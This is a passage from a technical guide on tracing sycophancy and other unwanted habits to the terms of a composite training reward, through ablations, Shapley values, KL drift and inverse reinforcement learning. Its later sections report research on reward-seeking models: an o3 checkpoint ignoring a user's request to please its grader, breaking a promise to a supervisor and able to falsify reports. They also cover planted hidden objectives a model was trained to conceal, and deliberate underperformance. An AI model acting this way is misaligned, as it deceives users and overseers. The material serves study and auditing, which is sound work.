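Comparing a trained model with a known good one can show that a composite reward favours the wrong behaviour, but to find out what the model would have learned under a different reward, a team has to change the reward and look at the result. The table shows what this requires for a reward with five terms, assuming the team still has the starting model and the model trained on all five.

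| Experiment | New training runs | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Re-rank sampled responses with new weights | 0 | Which existing responses the new weights favour |
| Train on one term at a time | 5 | What each term teaches by itself |
| Mix those five models | 0 more | What a given weighting would produce under a KL penalty |
| Leave out one term at a time | 5 | What each removal changes in the current reward |
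| Train on every subset | 30 | All separate effects and interactions |

### Re-ranking sampled responses

The team samples, say, 16 responses per prompt from the starting model, scores each one with every term, and keeps the response with the highest total. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes this procedure, best-of-N sampling, as an alternative to training against the same preference model. Once the scores are saved, the team can try new weights in seconds. If the selected responses flatter the user 30 per cent of the time under the full reward, but 10 per cent with the weight on the user-ratings term set to zero, that term favours flattery among answers the starting model already gives.

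Best-of-16 can make a response at most 16 times as likely as before, because at least one of the 16 draws has to produce it. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 responses therefore stays below 0.16 per cent, however high its score. Re-ranking also leaves the network unchanged, so it can't reveal a habit that spreads from one kind of prompt to another.

Fine-tuning the model on the selected responses partly fills this gap and usually takes less compute than reinforcement learning. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports such an experiment with an independently trained preference model. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs and rose by 1.5 percentage points overall. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about 4 times in 10,000. Reward hacking showed a larger change, falling by 6.2 points, but it fell in only 13 of the 20 runs, which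 could easily be chance.

### Mixing models trained on one term each

Suppose the team has trained one model $\pi_i$ on each term $R_i$, all from the same starting model and with the same KL penalty. If each has reached the optimum for its own term, then for weights that add up to one

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i R_i(x,y)\Big)$$

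The right-hand side is the ideal policy for the weighted sum, so the team can obtain it for any weights without further training. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this result to generate text. At each step, the method multiplies each model's log-probability for every candidate token by that model's weight, adds the results across models, and picks the token with the highest total.

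The same algebra can be used to remove a suspected term. The log-probabilities of the composite model, minus those of a model trained on the suspected term alone at the same weight, plus those of the starting model, ideally give the policy that training without the term would have produced. Shi and colleagues tried negative weights on a pair of models, one trained for better answers and one for safer answers. Lowering the weight on the safer model from 0 to −4 reduced the harmlessness score from −8.26 to −14.88, and the text remained coherent.

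If the mixture is about as sycophantic as the composite model, the summed scores are enough to explain the sycophancy. If it is much less sycophantic, joint training may have added some, or the mixture may be a poor approximation. Shi and colleagues bound the loss from imperfect models by $2e^{C}L$, where $L$ is the largest error in any response's log-probability and $C$ limits how far the models are from the starting model. A response's log-probability is a sum over all its tokens, so $L$ can be large for long answers, in which case the bound guarantees little. Choosing one token at a time adds another approximation.

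Without a KL penalty, the method has no guarantee. In an example from Shi and colleagues, one reward gives 1 to the first of four responses and −1 to the second, and the other reward does the reverse. Both rewards give 0.5 to one of the remaining responses and 0 to the other. Each single-reward model always produces the response its reward scores highest, so neither model shows which of the last two is the good compromise. Li and colleagues trained nearly all their models without a KL penalty, and mixing those models would run into this problem.

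An older approach interpolates the models' parameters. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) trained one network per reward from a shared starting point, then combined their parameters into a new network with $\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i$. Their working hypotheses were that the new network scores at least as well on every reward as the same weighted average of the original networks' scores, and that varying the $\lambda_i$ traces out the whole Pareto front. They compared interpolation with retraining at each weighting in two summarisation tasks with LLaMA-7B, measuring distance from an ideal point (lower is better). Interpolation came close to retraining with much less computation, scoring 0.367 against 0.340 in one task and 1.176 against 1.186 in the other.

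Shi and colleagues later proved that the second hypothesis can fail for models trained with a KL penalty. Even when it holds, the $\lambda_i$ that match a given set of reward weights may differ from those weights. With three equally weighted objectives, mixing the models' probabilities earned 12.8 per cent more reward than interpolating their parameters. With negative weights, the interpolated network only repeated the word "Start". An investigator can use interpolation to survey a range of trade-offs quickly, but can't reliably infer a term's weight from its interpolation coefficient.

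### How far each term moves the model by itself

The models trained on one term are informative before anyone mixes them. The simplest check is to count the unwanted behaviour in each. Li and colleagues also measured how far each term moves the model. They trained for 300 GRPO steps on a single term and then computed the reverse KL divergence from the starting model, per generated token, on 256 new prompts:

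$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{trained}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}})\big]}{\text{average response length}}$$

The auxiliary terms moved the model 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did on mathematics, and 12 to 21 times as far on programming. The forward divergence, which swaps the two models, did not reliably separate the terms.

| Auxiliary term and model | Reverse KL, auxiliary | Reverse KL, correctness | Forward KL, auxiliary | Forward KL, correctness |
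|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity, 1.7B | 3.47 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Brevity, 4B | 4.18 | 1.01 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Negative answers, 1.7B | 4.25 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Negative answers, 4B | 1.46 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The reverse divergence averages over the trained model's responses, while the forward divergence averages over the starting model's. If training adds a new behaviour in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of responses and leaves the rest unchanged, the trained model gives every old response at least $1-\varepsilon$ times its former probability, so the forward divergence is at most $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ this bound is 0.051, however strange the new behaviour is, because the starting model's responses almost never contain it.

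The trained model's text does contain it. If the behaviour had probability $q$ in the starting model, the reverse divergence is at least

$$\varepsilon\log\frac{\varepsilon}{q} + (1-\varepsilon)\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-q}$$

This is 0.49 if the behaviour's earlier probability was one in a million and 0.84 if it was one in a billion. Reverse KL therefore rises when a new behaviour appears, and rises more the less likely that behaviour used to be.

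When a behaviour disappears rather than appears, forward KL is the more sensitive measure. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, a model that kept only one of two equally common kinds of output had a reverse KL of 0.69 and a forward KL of 8.31. A reward term that trains an assistant to stop admitting doubt might barely raise reverse KL, so an investigator should compute both.

A term with low drift may still be bad, because reverse KL measures how unusual the learned behaviour was in the starting model, not whether anyone wants it. If the starting model already flatters users half the time, a term that makes it always flatter them adds only $\log 2$, about 0.69, to the drift per response. A term that makes it always admit doubt, when it used to do so once in 1,000 responses, adds 6.9. Li and colleagues use low drift to choose which term gets priority in their proposed repair, but they acknowledge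 that it does not guarantee agreement with what the designers want.

The ratios are also less reliable than they look. The two correctness runs on the 4B model used the same reward but drifted 1.01 and 0.52, so a ratio of 2.8 from single runs is weak evidence. Dividing by length can also change which model appears to drift more. If a brevity-trained model writes nine tokens and a correctness-trained one writes 300, the 1.7B figures correspond to totals of about 31 and 87 per response, so the correctness-trained model has the larger total drift despite drifting less per token.

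The score of a model trained on one term is also not an upper bound for that term. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, the helpfulness-only model scored 9.44 for helpfulness on Anthropic's public dataset, while the best model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness scored 12.87.

### Two terms that do little harm apart

Training on a term alone doesn't show what effect it has in combination with other terms. Suppose an assistant trained on its primary preference model is sycophantic in 8 per cent of responses. The developers then test two additional terms: U, a model of user ratings, and M, a model that scores how well a reply matches the user's mood. Adding U raises the rate to 14 per cent, adding M raises it to 12, and adding both raises it to 40. The GPT-4o update, which combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, may have been such a case.

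The separate effects are 6 points for U and 4 for M. If they simply added up, the rate with both would be 18 per cent. The interaction is the difference between this prediction and the real rate:

$$40 - 14 - 12 + 8 = 22$$

Removing U from the full reward lowers the rate from 40 to 12, and removing M lowers it to 14. These leave-one-out effects of 28 and 26 points add up to 54, more than the total rise of 32, because each includes the full interaction.

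The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, divides the rise between the terms. With $v(S)$ for the rate after training with the set of added terms $S$, and $K$ for the number of terms that could be added, term $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

This is the term's average effect over every possible order of adding the terms. U contributes 6 points if it comes first and 28 if it comes second, so its value is 17. M's value is the average of 4 and 26, or 15. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists four properties that only this formula satisfies together. The values add up to the total, interchangeable terms get equal values, a term that never changes the outcome gets zero, and the values for a sum of two outcomes are the sums of the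 values for each.

| Effect on sycophancy, in percentage points | U | M | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the primary model alone | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Removed from the full reward | 28 | 26 | 54 |
| Shapley value | 17 | 15 | 32 |

The first row is for a team deciding whether to add U to a system that lacks M, and the second is for a team that already has both terms and wants to know what deleting one would achieve. The Shapley values divide responsibility between the terms but don't predict the result of any particular experiment. For example, U's Shapley value is 17 points, but deleting U lowers the rate by 28. None of the rows shows that U is the sole cause, since most of the rise needs both terms and deleting either one removes most of it. Although U has the larger number in every row, a team could reasonably delete M and keep U if the ratings were more useful.

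The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. As in the business-plan example, terms that add up in log-odds can interact strongly in percentage points. Here U raises the log-odds of sycophancy by 0.63 and M by 0.45. Added together, these effects would raise the rate from 8 to about 20 per cent, half the observed 40. The training dynamics may explain the rest, or the average may combine prompts that respond very differently. Repeating the calculation on groups of similar prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

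### When removing a term changes nothing

Terms can also mask each other. Li and colleagues trained the 4B model on correctness, brevity and negative answers together, completing the set of combinations of the two auxiliary terms.

| Terms added to correctness, 4B model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 50.3% |
| Brevity | 20.7% |
| Negative answers | 3.4% |
| Both | 1.8% |

Adding the brevity term to a correctness-only reward lowers the score by 29.6 points. Removing it from the full reward raises the score by only 1.6 points, because the negative-answer term still severely degrades the model. A team that ran only the leave-one-out experiment would conclude that the brevity term was almost harmless, and would run into the problem again after removing the negative-answer term.

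The same thing happens with other parts of a training recipe. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found that adding higher-precision computation of the final layer to a baseline raised the estimated ceiling on the pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing it from their finished recipe, at 16,000 GPU-hours per run, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. It did help a larger model, and they kept it.

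Shapley values do not distinguish terms that mask each other from terms that depend on each other. If U and M each brought sycophancy to 38 per cent alone and to 40 per cent together, their values would be 16 and 16, almost the same as the 17 and 15 in the earlier example. But here, removing either term would lower the rate by only 2 points. Investigators should therefore report the rate for every combination of terms alongside any Shapley values.

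*CO-GRAFT* (2026) does this for a search agent with four roles, such as reasoning and decision-making. It measures all 16 combinations of roles that the trained policy can take over, from none to all four, and splits the total gain into 15 separate and joint effects. Each role's Shapley value is its own effect plus half of every pair effect it takes part in, a third of every three-way effect and a quarter of the four-way effect. For one small model, using the trained policy only for reasoning gained 18.8 points, and reasoning's Shapley value was 20.6, so the value mostly reflected an independent improvement. In another case, the gain credited to reasoning appeared only when the trained policy also made the decisions, and *CO-GRAFT* warns against interpreting reasoning's Shapley value on its own there.

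### What else can differ between two runs

Training twice on the same reward gives two different models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports harmfulness scores of 0.73 and 0.82 for Llama models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their random seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variance between such reruns was roughly twice the variance from sampling test questions. Testing each model on more prompts doesn't reduce the variation between reruns.

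If reruns vary with a standard deviation of 3 points and the team trains once on each combination, the standard error of U's separate effect is about 4.2 points, which is larger than M's effect and not much below U's. The interaction has a standard error of 6 points because it combines four runs, but at 22 points it is still more than three times its standard error. A Shapley value for two terms has a standard error of 3 points. Single runs would therefore be enough to support the example's main finding, but not to rank U above M.

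For a formal test, the sample size is the number of runs. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied models that learn to cheat on coding tests and then misbehave more widely. They tried to prevent the wider misbehavior by first training the model on documents that portray the cheating as acceptable, but the documents made it worse. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in the five without them. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, and only one puts the four highest scores in the group with documents, which gives $p = 0.008$. With three runs against three, the smallest possible $p$-value is 0.05, and with two against two it is 0.17.

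In some of Jose and Stastny's runs, the model never learned to cheat, and those runs showed no rise in misalignment. When a behaviour depends on something the model discovers by chance during training, the average over runs can differ from every individual run. Plotting every run avoids this problem.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) comes close to a full ablation on a real model. It compares weighted sums of three terms, for information, prediction and correctness, but has only one run of each and acknowledges that the differences could be noise. One model apparently became less sycophantic because it had collapsed into giving the same answer whatever the user said. Another improved almost as much as the model with the full reward, although its reward did not depend on its answer. The prompt, which described a reward for unexpectedly common answers, may have discouraged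 agreement by itself. An ablation therefore needs to measure general quality as well as sycophancy, and to use the same prompts in every run.

Deleting a term also changes the strength of the others. If the team drops the last of three terms weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rescales the other weights to add up to one, the remaining terms become 1.25 times as strong relative to the KL penalty. GRPO rescales even if the team doesn't, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. In the earlier group of 16 responses, deleting the brevity term raises the advantage of the correct long response from 0.63 to 2.65. To remove a term without this rescaling, the team can leave it out of the numerator of the advantage but still divide by the standard deviation of the full reward.

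The runs may also be at different stages of training. A model with 14 per cent sycophancy after 300 steps might reach 40 per cent after 900, in which case the second term only made sycophancy rise faster. Comparing whole training curves is a better way to catch this than comparing final checkpoints, and it helps to compare the models at equal KL distance from the starting model as well as at equal steps.

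Fine-tuning data can carry a habit into a run that no longer has the reward, as happened with the goblins. OpenAI notes that reusing a model's outputs in preference data can also spread the habit. If a team deletes a reward term but starts from a checkpoint trained on such data, the behaviour may persist, and the term will appear not to have caused it. Separating the effects of the term and the data takes four runs, one for each combination of with or without the term and with or without the affected data. Any preference model trained on that data also needs retraining.

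Ablating small models takes less compute, but the results can be misleading. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on hard mathematics with rewards for correctness and brevity, it collapsed to guesses of about eight tokens. It still scored 17.2 per cent, compared with 20.1 per cent when trained for correctness alone. Guessing lowered its score by only about 3 points because the model was so weak at these problems. The same kind of collapse lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 30 points.

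Khatri and colleagues show that extrapolation can work. They fitted an S-shaped curve of pass rate against computation to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of each run, and it closely predicted the next 8,000. They also found that some methods led at small scale but fell behind at large scale. But a curve that rises smoothly to a ceiling cannot predict a late collapse like that of the 30-billion-parameter model rewarded for negative answers.

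For pretraining, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) recommends testing each change on a series of increasingly large models and accepting it only if the benefit holds across them. The small runs must also reproduce the data limits of the final run. A reward ablation could follow the same rule, with each small model training on its prompts as many times as the large model will.

### A design for three to five runs

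A team that can do only a few runs should first use re-ranking and the term-by-term scores to pick the two terms most likely to be causing the problem. If it plans to use a smaller model, it should check that the full reward produces the problem in that model, which takes an extra run. All the runs should share a starting checkpoint, prompts and number of updates, and the team should fix its measure of sycophancy before seeing any results.

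The first new run leaves out both suspected terms. In the example, sycophancy would fall from 40 to 8 per cent, which would show that at least one of them is involved. The second and third runs each leave out a different one of the two terms, so the three runs and the existing model cover all four combinations. If there is money for two more runs, repeating the full reward and the most promising removal with new seeds is more useful than testing a third term, because the team will base its decision on the difference between those two. The removal the team chooses still needs a run at full scale.

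If sycophancy stays near 40 per cent with both suspected terms removed, the team can skip the second and third runs. It should then test the remaining terms together, and check the starting model and the fine-tuning data for sycophancy that predates these rewards.

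## Tendencies that no reward term accounts for

Sometimes no reward term scores the unwanted behaviour higher, no change to the terms' weights removes it, and the starting model did not show it. In that case, the reward may lack a term for something that matters, or the model may have learned a goal that matches none of the terms.

### An objective that nobody measured

A coding assistant has a limited number of tokens for each task. If the reward covers its code and explanations but not whether it checked its work, running tests leaves fewer tokens for what the reward measures. Training can then make checking rarer even though no term penalises it.

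*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of competition. The state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Each attribute has a minimum value, and a resource constraint limits which combinations are possible, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The designer's proxy reward rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest, and an optimiser changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

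If this process settles at a final state, every unmeasured attribute ends at its floor. Otherwise, the optimiser could still lower an unmeasured attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise a measured one, and so increase the proxy.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can total at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being start at 7 each. The two attributes in each pair change together, and no attribute can fall below zero.

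| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimisation helps at first, then does harm. The last step raises the proxy by only 0.14 and lowers utility by 1.86.

The loss stays modest here because the floor is zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers lower floors. It assumes that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than any given utility level. Under that assumption, full optimisation of the proxy pushes utility below any given level if the floor of an unmeasured attribute is low enough. For example, let utility be $a+b$ with the constraint $e^a+e^b\le 2$, and let the proxy count only $a$. Starting from $a=b=0$, the optimiser can't raise $a$ above about 0.69, but it keeps lowering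 $b$ to bring $a$ closer to that limit. When $b$ reaches −10, utility is about −9.3.

Real composite rewards may not meet these conditions. If running tests improves the code and the reward measures the code well, testing can become more common as the reward rises. A KL penalty or early stopping may also halt training near the peak. A poor starting point leaves room for improvement. A recommender that began with all four attributes at 2.5 would go from a utility of 10 to 14.14, although 20 was possible.

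### How to find a missing term

Two states of the recommender can both have revenue and engagement at 5, while diversity and well-being are at 5 in one and zero in the other. Every reward term gives the two states the same score, so combining the terms with a weighted sum, minimum or gate does too. Testing the terms one at a time would find no fault, because the engagement term measures engagement correctly. Wang and colleagues similarly note in their survey that a flawed reward can give a language model the same score for a valid proof and a fabricated argument.

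An investigator therefore needs information from outside the reward. They can collect pairs of responses to the same prompt that score almost equally on every term, then have two people independently choose the better response in each pair, using more information than the terms do, for instance by running the code. If the terms captured everything the judges care about, the judges would agree on about half the pairs by chance. Agreement on 60 per cent of 200 pairs, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 53 to 67, would mean that the judges see something the terms don't measure. The judges' reasons help identify it, but the developers still have to decide whether it matters.

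The team can also track qualities that no reward term measures during training. If the assistant rarely checked its work before training and the rate stays flat, the reward has not changed the habit. If checking declines as the reward rises, the existing terms probably work against it. An edit test can then show whether the brevity rule rewards the lack of checking itself or only the shorter answers that come with it.

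### Models that pursue the score itself

A model can also learn to aim for a high score, whatever the scoring rule is. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, presents a way to measure this. The researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its answers, and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. In one transcript they selected, a user asked for an odd number, but stray metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model, a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, deliberately ignored the user's request.

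Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model may hack its reward by skipping difficult tests out of habit, without representing a grader. A reward-seeking model may behave perfectly as long as the grader rewards good behaviour, which makes it impossible to distinguish from a model that does what its developers want.

To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that presented a claim as true. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer explicit loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The documents described what each party prefers but never showed a model acting on those preferences, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers did not put these claims in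 the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

The opposing preference is there because a simpler version of the experiment failed. When the documents covered a single authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would support the law, and started writing comprehensions. A model could likewise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. If users want the opposite, that inference no longer works. With $G$ for the grader, $D$ for the opposing authority and $f$ for the feature, the measure is

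$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G \text{ prefers } f,\; D \text{ prefers not-}f) \;-\; \text{rate}_f(G \text{ prefers not-}f,\; D \text{ prefers } f)$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The paper mostly reports the gap in log-odds because rates near 0 or 100 per cent have little room to move.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three coding-style choices on 14 sets of tasks, setting the grader in turn against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. On average, the gap in the grader's favour over each of these authorities grew during training. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so later checkpoints had probably not just become better at absorbing documents. But the rise was uneven, and the evidence for it was mixed on some sets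 of tasks.

In one test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, but it can only finish the job by using it. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership reward different things, one task completion and the other honesty.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
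|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise less often in the second condition, even though the leadership there wanted the task done, so it was not following the leadership. It had already broken the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before any of this fine-tuning, so the documents about completion barely changed its behaviour, while those about honesty nearly stopped it from breaking the promise. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

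The method also did fairly well on models with known aims. In most tests, it identified the authority that Højmark and colleagues had trained a model to please, although it failed for the user-pleasing model on three of four sets of tasks. When Redwood Research, an AI safety group, trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For another model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The o3 trend comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. A small gap is also hard to interpret, because the model may have failed to recall the documents.

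### What reward-seeking does to attribution

A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about the composite reward, and those beliefs can be wrong. Removing a term may therefore give a misleading answer about whether that term caused a behaviour.

Suppose the coding assistant has learned that confident reports score well. The team deletes the friendliness term and continues training from the same checkpoint. If the assistant still believes that confidence scores well, it may keep claiming that bugs are fixed, and the team may wrongly conclude that the term did not contribute to the false claims. If the assistant notices the change and becomes candid, the team may conclude that the goal is gone. But the assistant may still be aiming for a high score and have changed only how it tries to get one. The false claims could then return whenever a task seems to reward confidence. Højmark and colleagues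 have the same worry about training against bad behaviour in general, which may teach a model what the grader rewards in one setting without changing its aims.

Retraining from the original starting model, as in a normal ablation, avoids carrying over the old belief about what is scored, but it does not show whether the new model is reward-seeking. To test this, the team could instil opposite beliefs about the grader in copies of the model trained with the term and copies of the model retrained without it. If both models shift equally far towards what they believe the grader favours, removing the term has probably changed only what the model thinks is scored.

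### Auditing a model with a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately built a model with a hidden objective. They first trained it on synthetic documents about flaws that preference models supposedly have, such as giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal its objective. The finished model also exploited flaws that had appeared only in the documents.

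No training reward had encouraged the model to exploit the held-out flaws, so anyone tracing behaviours to reward terms one by one would find no term responsible for it. A single goal, doing whatever preference models score highly, explains both the trained and the untrained behaviours. The model learned what they score highly from documents, which an investigator who read only the reward code would never see.

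Four teams who did not know the objective then audited the model, and three of them found it. Their methods included searching the training data, prompting the model in ways designed to expose its behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders to look for revealing features inside the network. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of planted flaws at 52 and cites the game as evidence of how difficult audits are, since some auditors failed even after tens of hours of work. It also describes another game, in which auditors had to tell which of five models were underperforming on purpose and classified only one correctly.

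Kocher and colleagues offer a first step that takes fewer resources. They run the model from before and after fine-tuning on the same ordinary text. At each position, they list the tokens whose scores rose most, then count how often each token appears across the lists. A model fine-tuned on false facts about baking may raise the score of "cake" even in unrelated text. On models with planted preference-model flaws, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the flaws. An auditor still has to work out what the model does with the topics these tokens suggest, and why.

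Planted objectives may also be easier to find than ones that arise during ordinary training. Kocher and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that narrow fine-tuning leaves unrealistically obvious traces, which fade when developers mix in unrelated data. Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging but probably overstates how often an audit would find a goal that nobody planted.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

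Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain a policy's behaviour. If training with a KL penalty has reached the optimum, the total reward is the induced reward from earlier, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. The policy therefore determines the total reward except for that amount and the scale $\beta$.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate this reward in *IR³* by training a separate network to pick the trained model's response out of a set that includes four from the starting model. They tested the method on versions of Llama-2-7B trained with five known preference models. The recovered rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real ones. New policies trained on the recovered rewards were hard to tell from the originals, winning 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-4.

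Beigi and colleagues diagnose reward hacking by breaking the recovered reward into features and looking for those that contribute unusually heavily to it on known hacks. They acknowledge that this step is of limited use against unanticipated hacks, because it needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples.

Other results show how loosely behaviour can constrain a reward in practice. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) recovered eight rewards from a small model trained to avoid toxic text. All eight separated toxic from harmless text about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. This variety is a problem for an investigator who wants to know which reward produced a habit, though Joselowitz and colleagues regard it as a strength because it offers several readings of people's preferences.

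*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) addresses the ambiguity by estimating a probability distribution over rewards, which narrows as more data arrive. A policy trained on the reward estimated from the first of five batches avoided toxic words by writing repetitive or broken-off text. Training on the rewards from later batches reduced toxicity about as much as training on the real reward. The method did less well on helpfulness, where the recovered reward scored the trained model's response higher in about 73 per cent of pairs.

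The method can report a narrow distribution for a weight that the data leave uncertain, because it approximates the weights on different features as independent. For example, if agreement and warmth always occur together, the data constrain only the sum of their weights. If each weight starts with a variance of 1 and the method then reports a variance of 0.01, the true variance of each is still about 0.50.

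### Why many rewards and weightings fit the same policy

Even a perfectly recovered total does not reveal the terms behind it. Choose any function $r_1$ and any nonzero weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and define

$$r_2 = \frac{R - w_1 r_1}{w_2}$$

For a fixed total reward $R = w_1r_1 + w_2r_2$, the ideal policy is the same whatever $r_1$ was. Nobody can therefore tell from behaviour alone whether a composite reward contained a flattery term or how much weight it had.

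The ambiguity grows if an investigator wants to know which word or step earned the reward. Let $\Phi$ be any function of the text written so far that is zero once the response is complete. Adding $\Phi(\text{next}) - \Phi(\text{current})$ to the reward for each token changes which tokens appear to earn the reward. Over the whole response, the additions sum to $-\Phi(x)$, which depends only on the prompt $x$, so the policy stays the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves a general version for policies that choose actions with probabilities exponential in their value. The behaviour of such a policy determines the reward up to changes of this kind and shifts of reward between possible next states that leave the average unchanged.

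A policy that always takes the best action reveals even less. In the earlier example with three policies, every weight on helpfulness above 0.5 leads to policy A, so we can't tell from A which of those weights was used.

An investigator inside the company usually knows the reward terms. For any two responses to a prompt, the log-odds formula for a weighted sum then gives one equation linking the change in log-odds during training to the ratios $w_k/\beta$. With $K$ terms, $K$ pairs of responses are enough to find every ratio, provided the score differences are linearly independent. If an agreement term and a warmth term always give the same scores, the investigator can find only the sum of their weights. Adding responses that are warm but disagree with the user separates the two weights. The problem is harder when the terms are unknown. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning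 to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) studies how to learn several objectives from comparisons, and its guarantees weaken with each added objective and are vacuous above three.

The same equation can show how much of a habit the terms leave unexplained. In the earlier test of false "fixed" messages, the three terms together contributed about 2.4 to the log-odds. If the log-odds rose by 4.0, the remaining 1.6 came from something else, such as imperfect training or a habit that spread from other tasks, as the goblins did. The investigator should use the configured weights here, because fitted weights can absorb part of the unexplained effect.

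A missing objective may leave no unexplained tendency, because the existing terms can fully explain a policy that neglects what they don't measure. The same is true of reward-seeking. If the model's beliefs about the grader are correct, it can behave on the training prompts exactly as the composite reward favours, and inverse reinforcement learning will return that reward. Reward-seeking becomes visible only where what the model believes will score well conflicts with what the developers want.

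## Choosing a repair for each source and checking it

A repair should change only the part of training that caused the behaviour, so that repeating the earlier test can show whether the repair worked.

| Where the fault lies | Repair to try first | Test to repeat afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One term rewards the behaviour | Remove, correct or retrain the term | Edit responses and score both versions |
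| The weights or the aggregation rule | Lower a weight, adapt it during training, or gate the term | Score the new model and a known good one |
| No term measures what matters | Build a new term | Ask people to compare responses that score equally |
| Old model outputs in the training data | Filter the data and restart from a checkpoint that never saw it | Count the behaviour before reinforcement learning begins |
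| A goal the model learned beyond the terms | Retrain from the starting model, with tasks on which the unwanted aim scores badly | Try tasks on which the two aims conflict |

### Retraining a faulty preference model

Developers can remove a reward term they don't need. OpenAI could drop the reward that favoured goblins because it had retired the personality that the reward served. If developers still want what the term was meant to measure, they have to correct it. They can rewrite a length rule in minutes, but a preference model is harder to correct because it learns the unwanted feature from the same data as the quality it should measure.

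ODIN, which Lichang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to separate the two for length. Its preference model has two outputs, one trained to correlate with response length and the other trained not to, and reinforcement learning uses only the second. The method can correct only for a feature that somebody has already identified. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), Zhang, Liu and colleagues used ODIN to train a policy on prompts from a different source than the preference data. The policy's score from a separate "gold" preference model fell during reinforcement learning, so correcting for length alone was not enough.

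Their own method, SMORM, also gives one network two kinds of output. One output learns from pairwise choices and the other predicts numerical ratings of attributes such as correctness, coherence and verbosity:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(w_S^\top f(x,y_c) - w_S^\top f(x,y_r)\big)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|W_M^\top f(x,y) - \mathbf{a}\big\|^2$$

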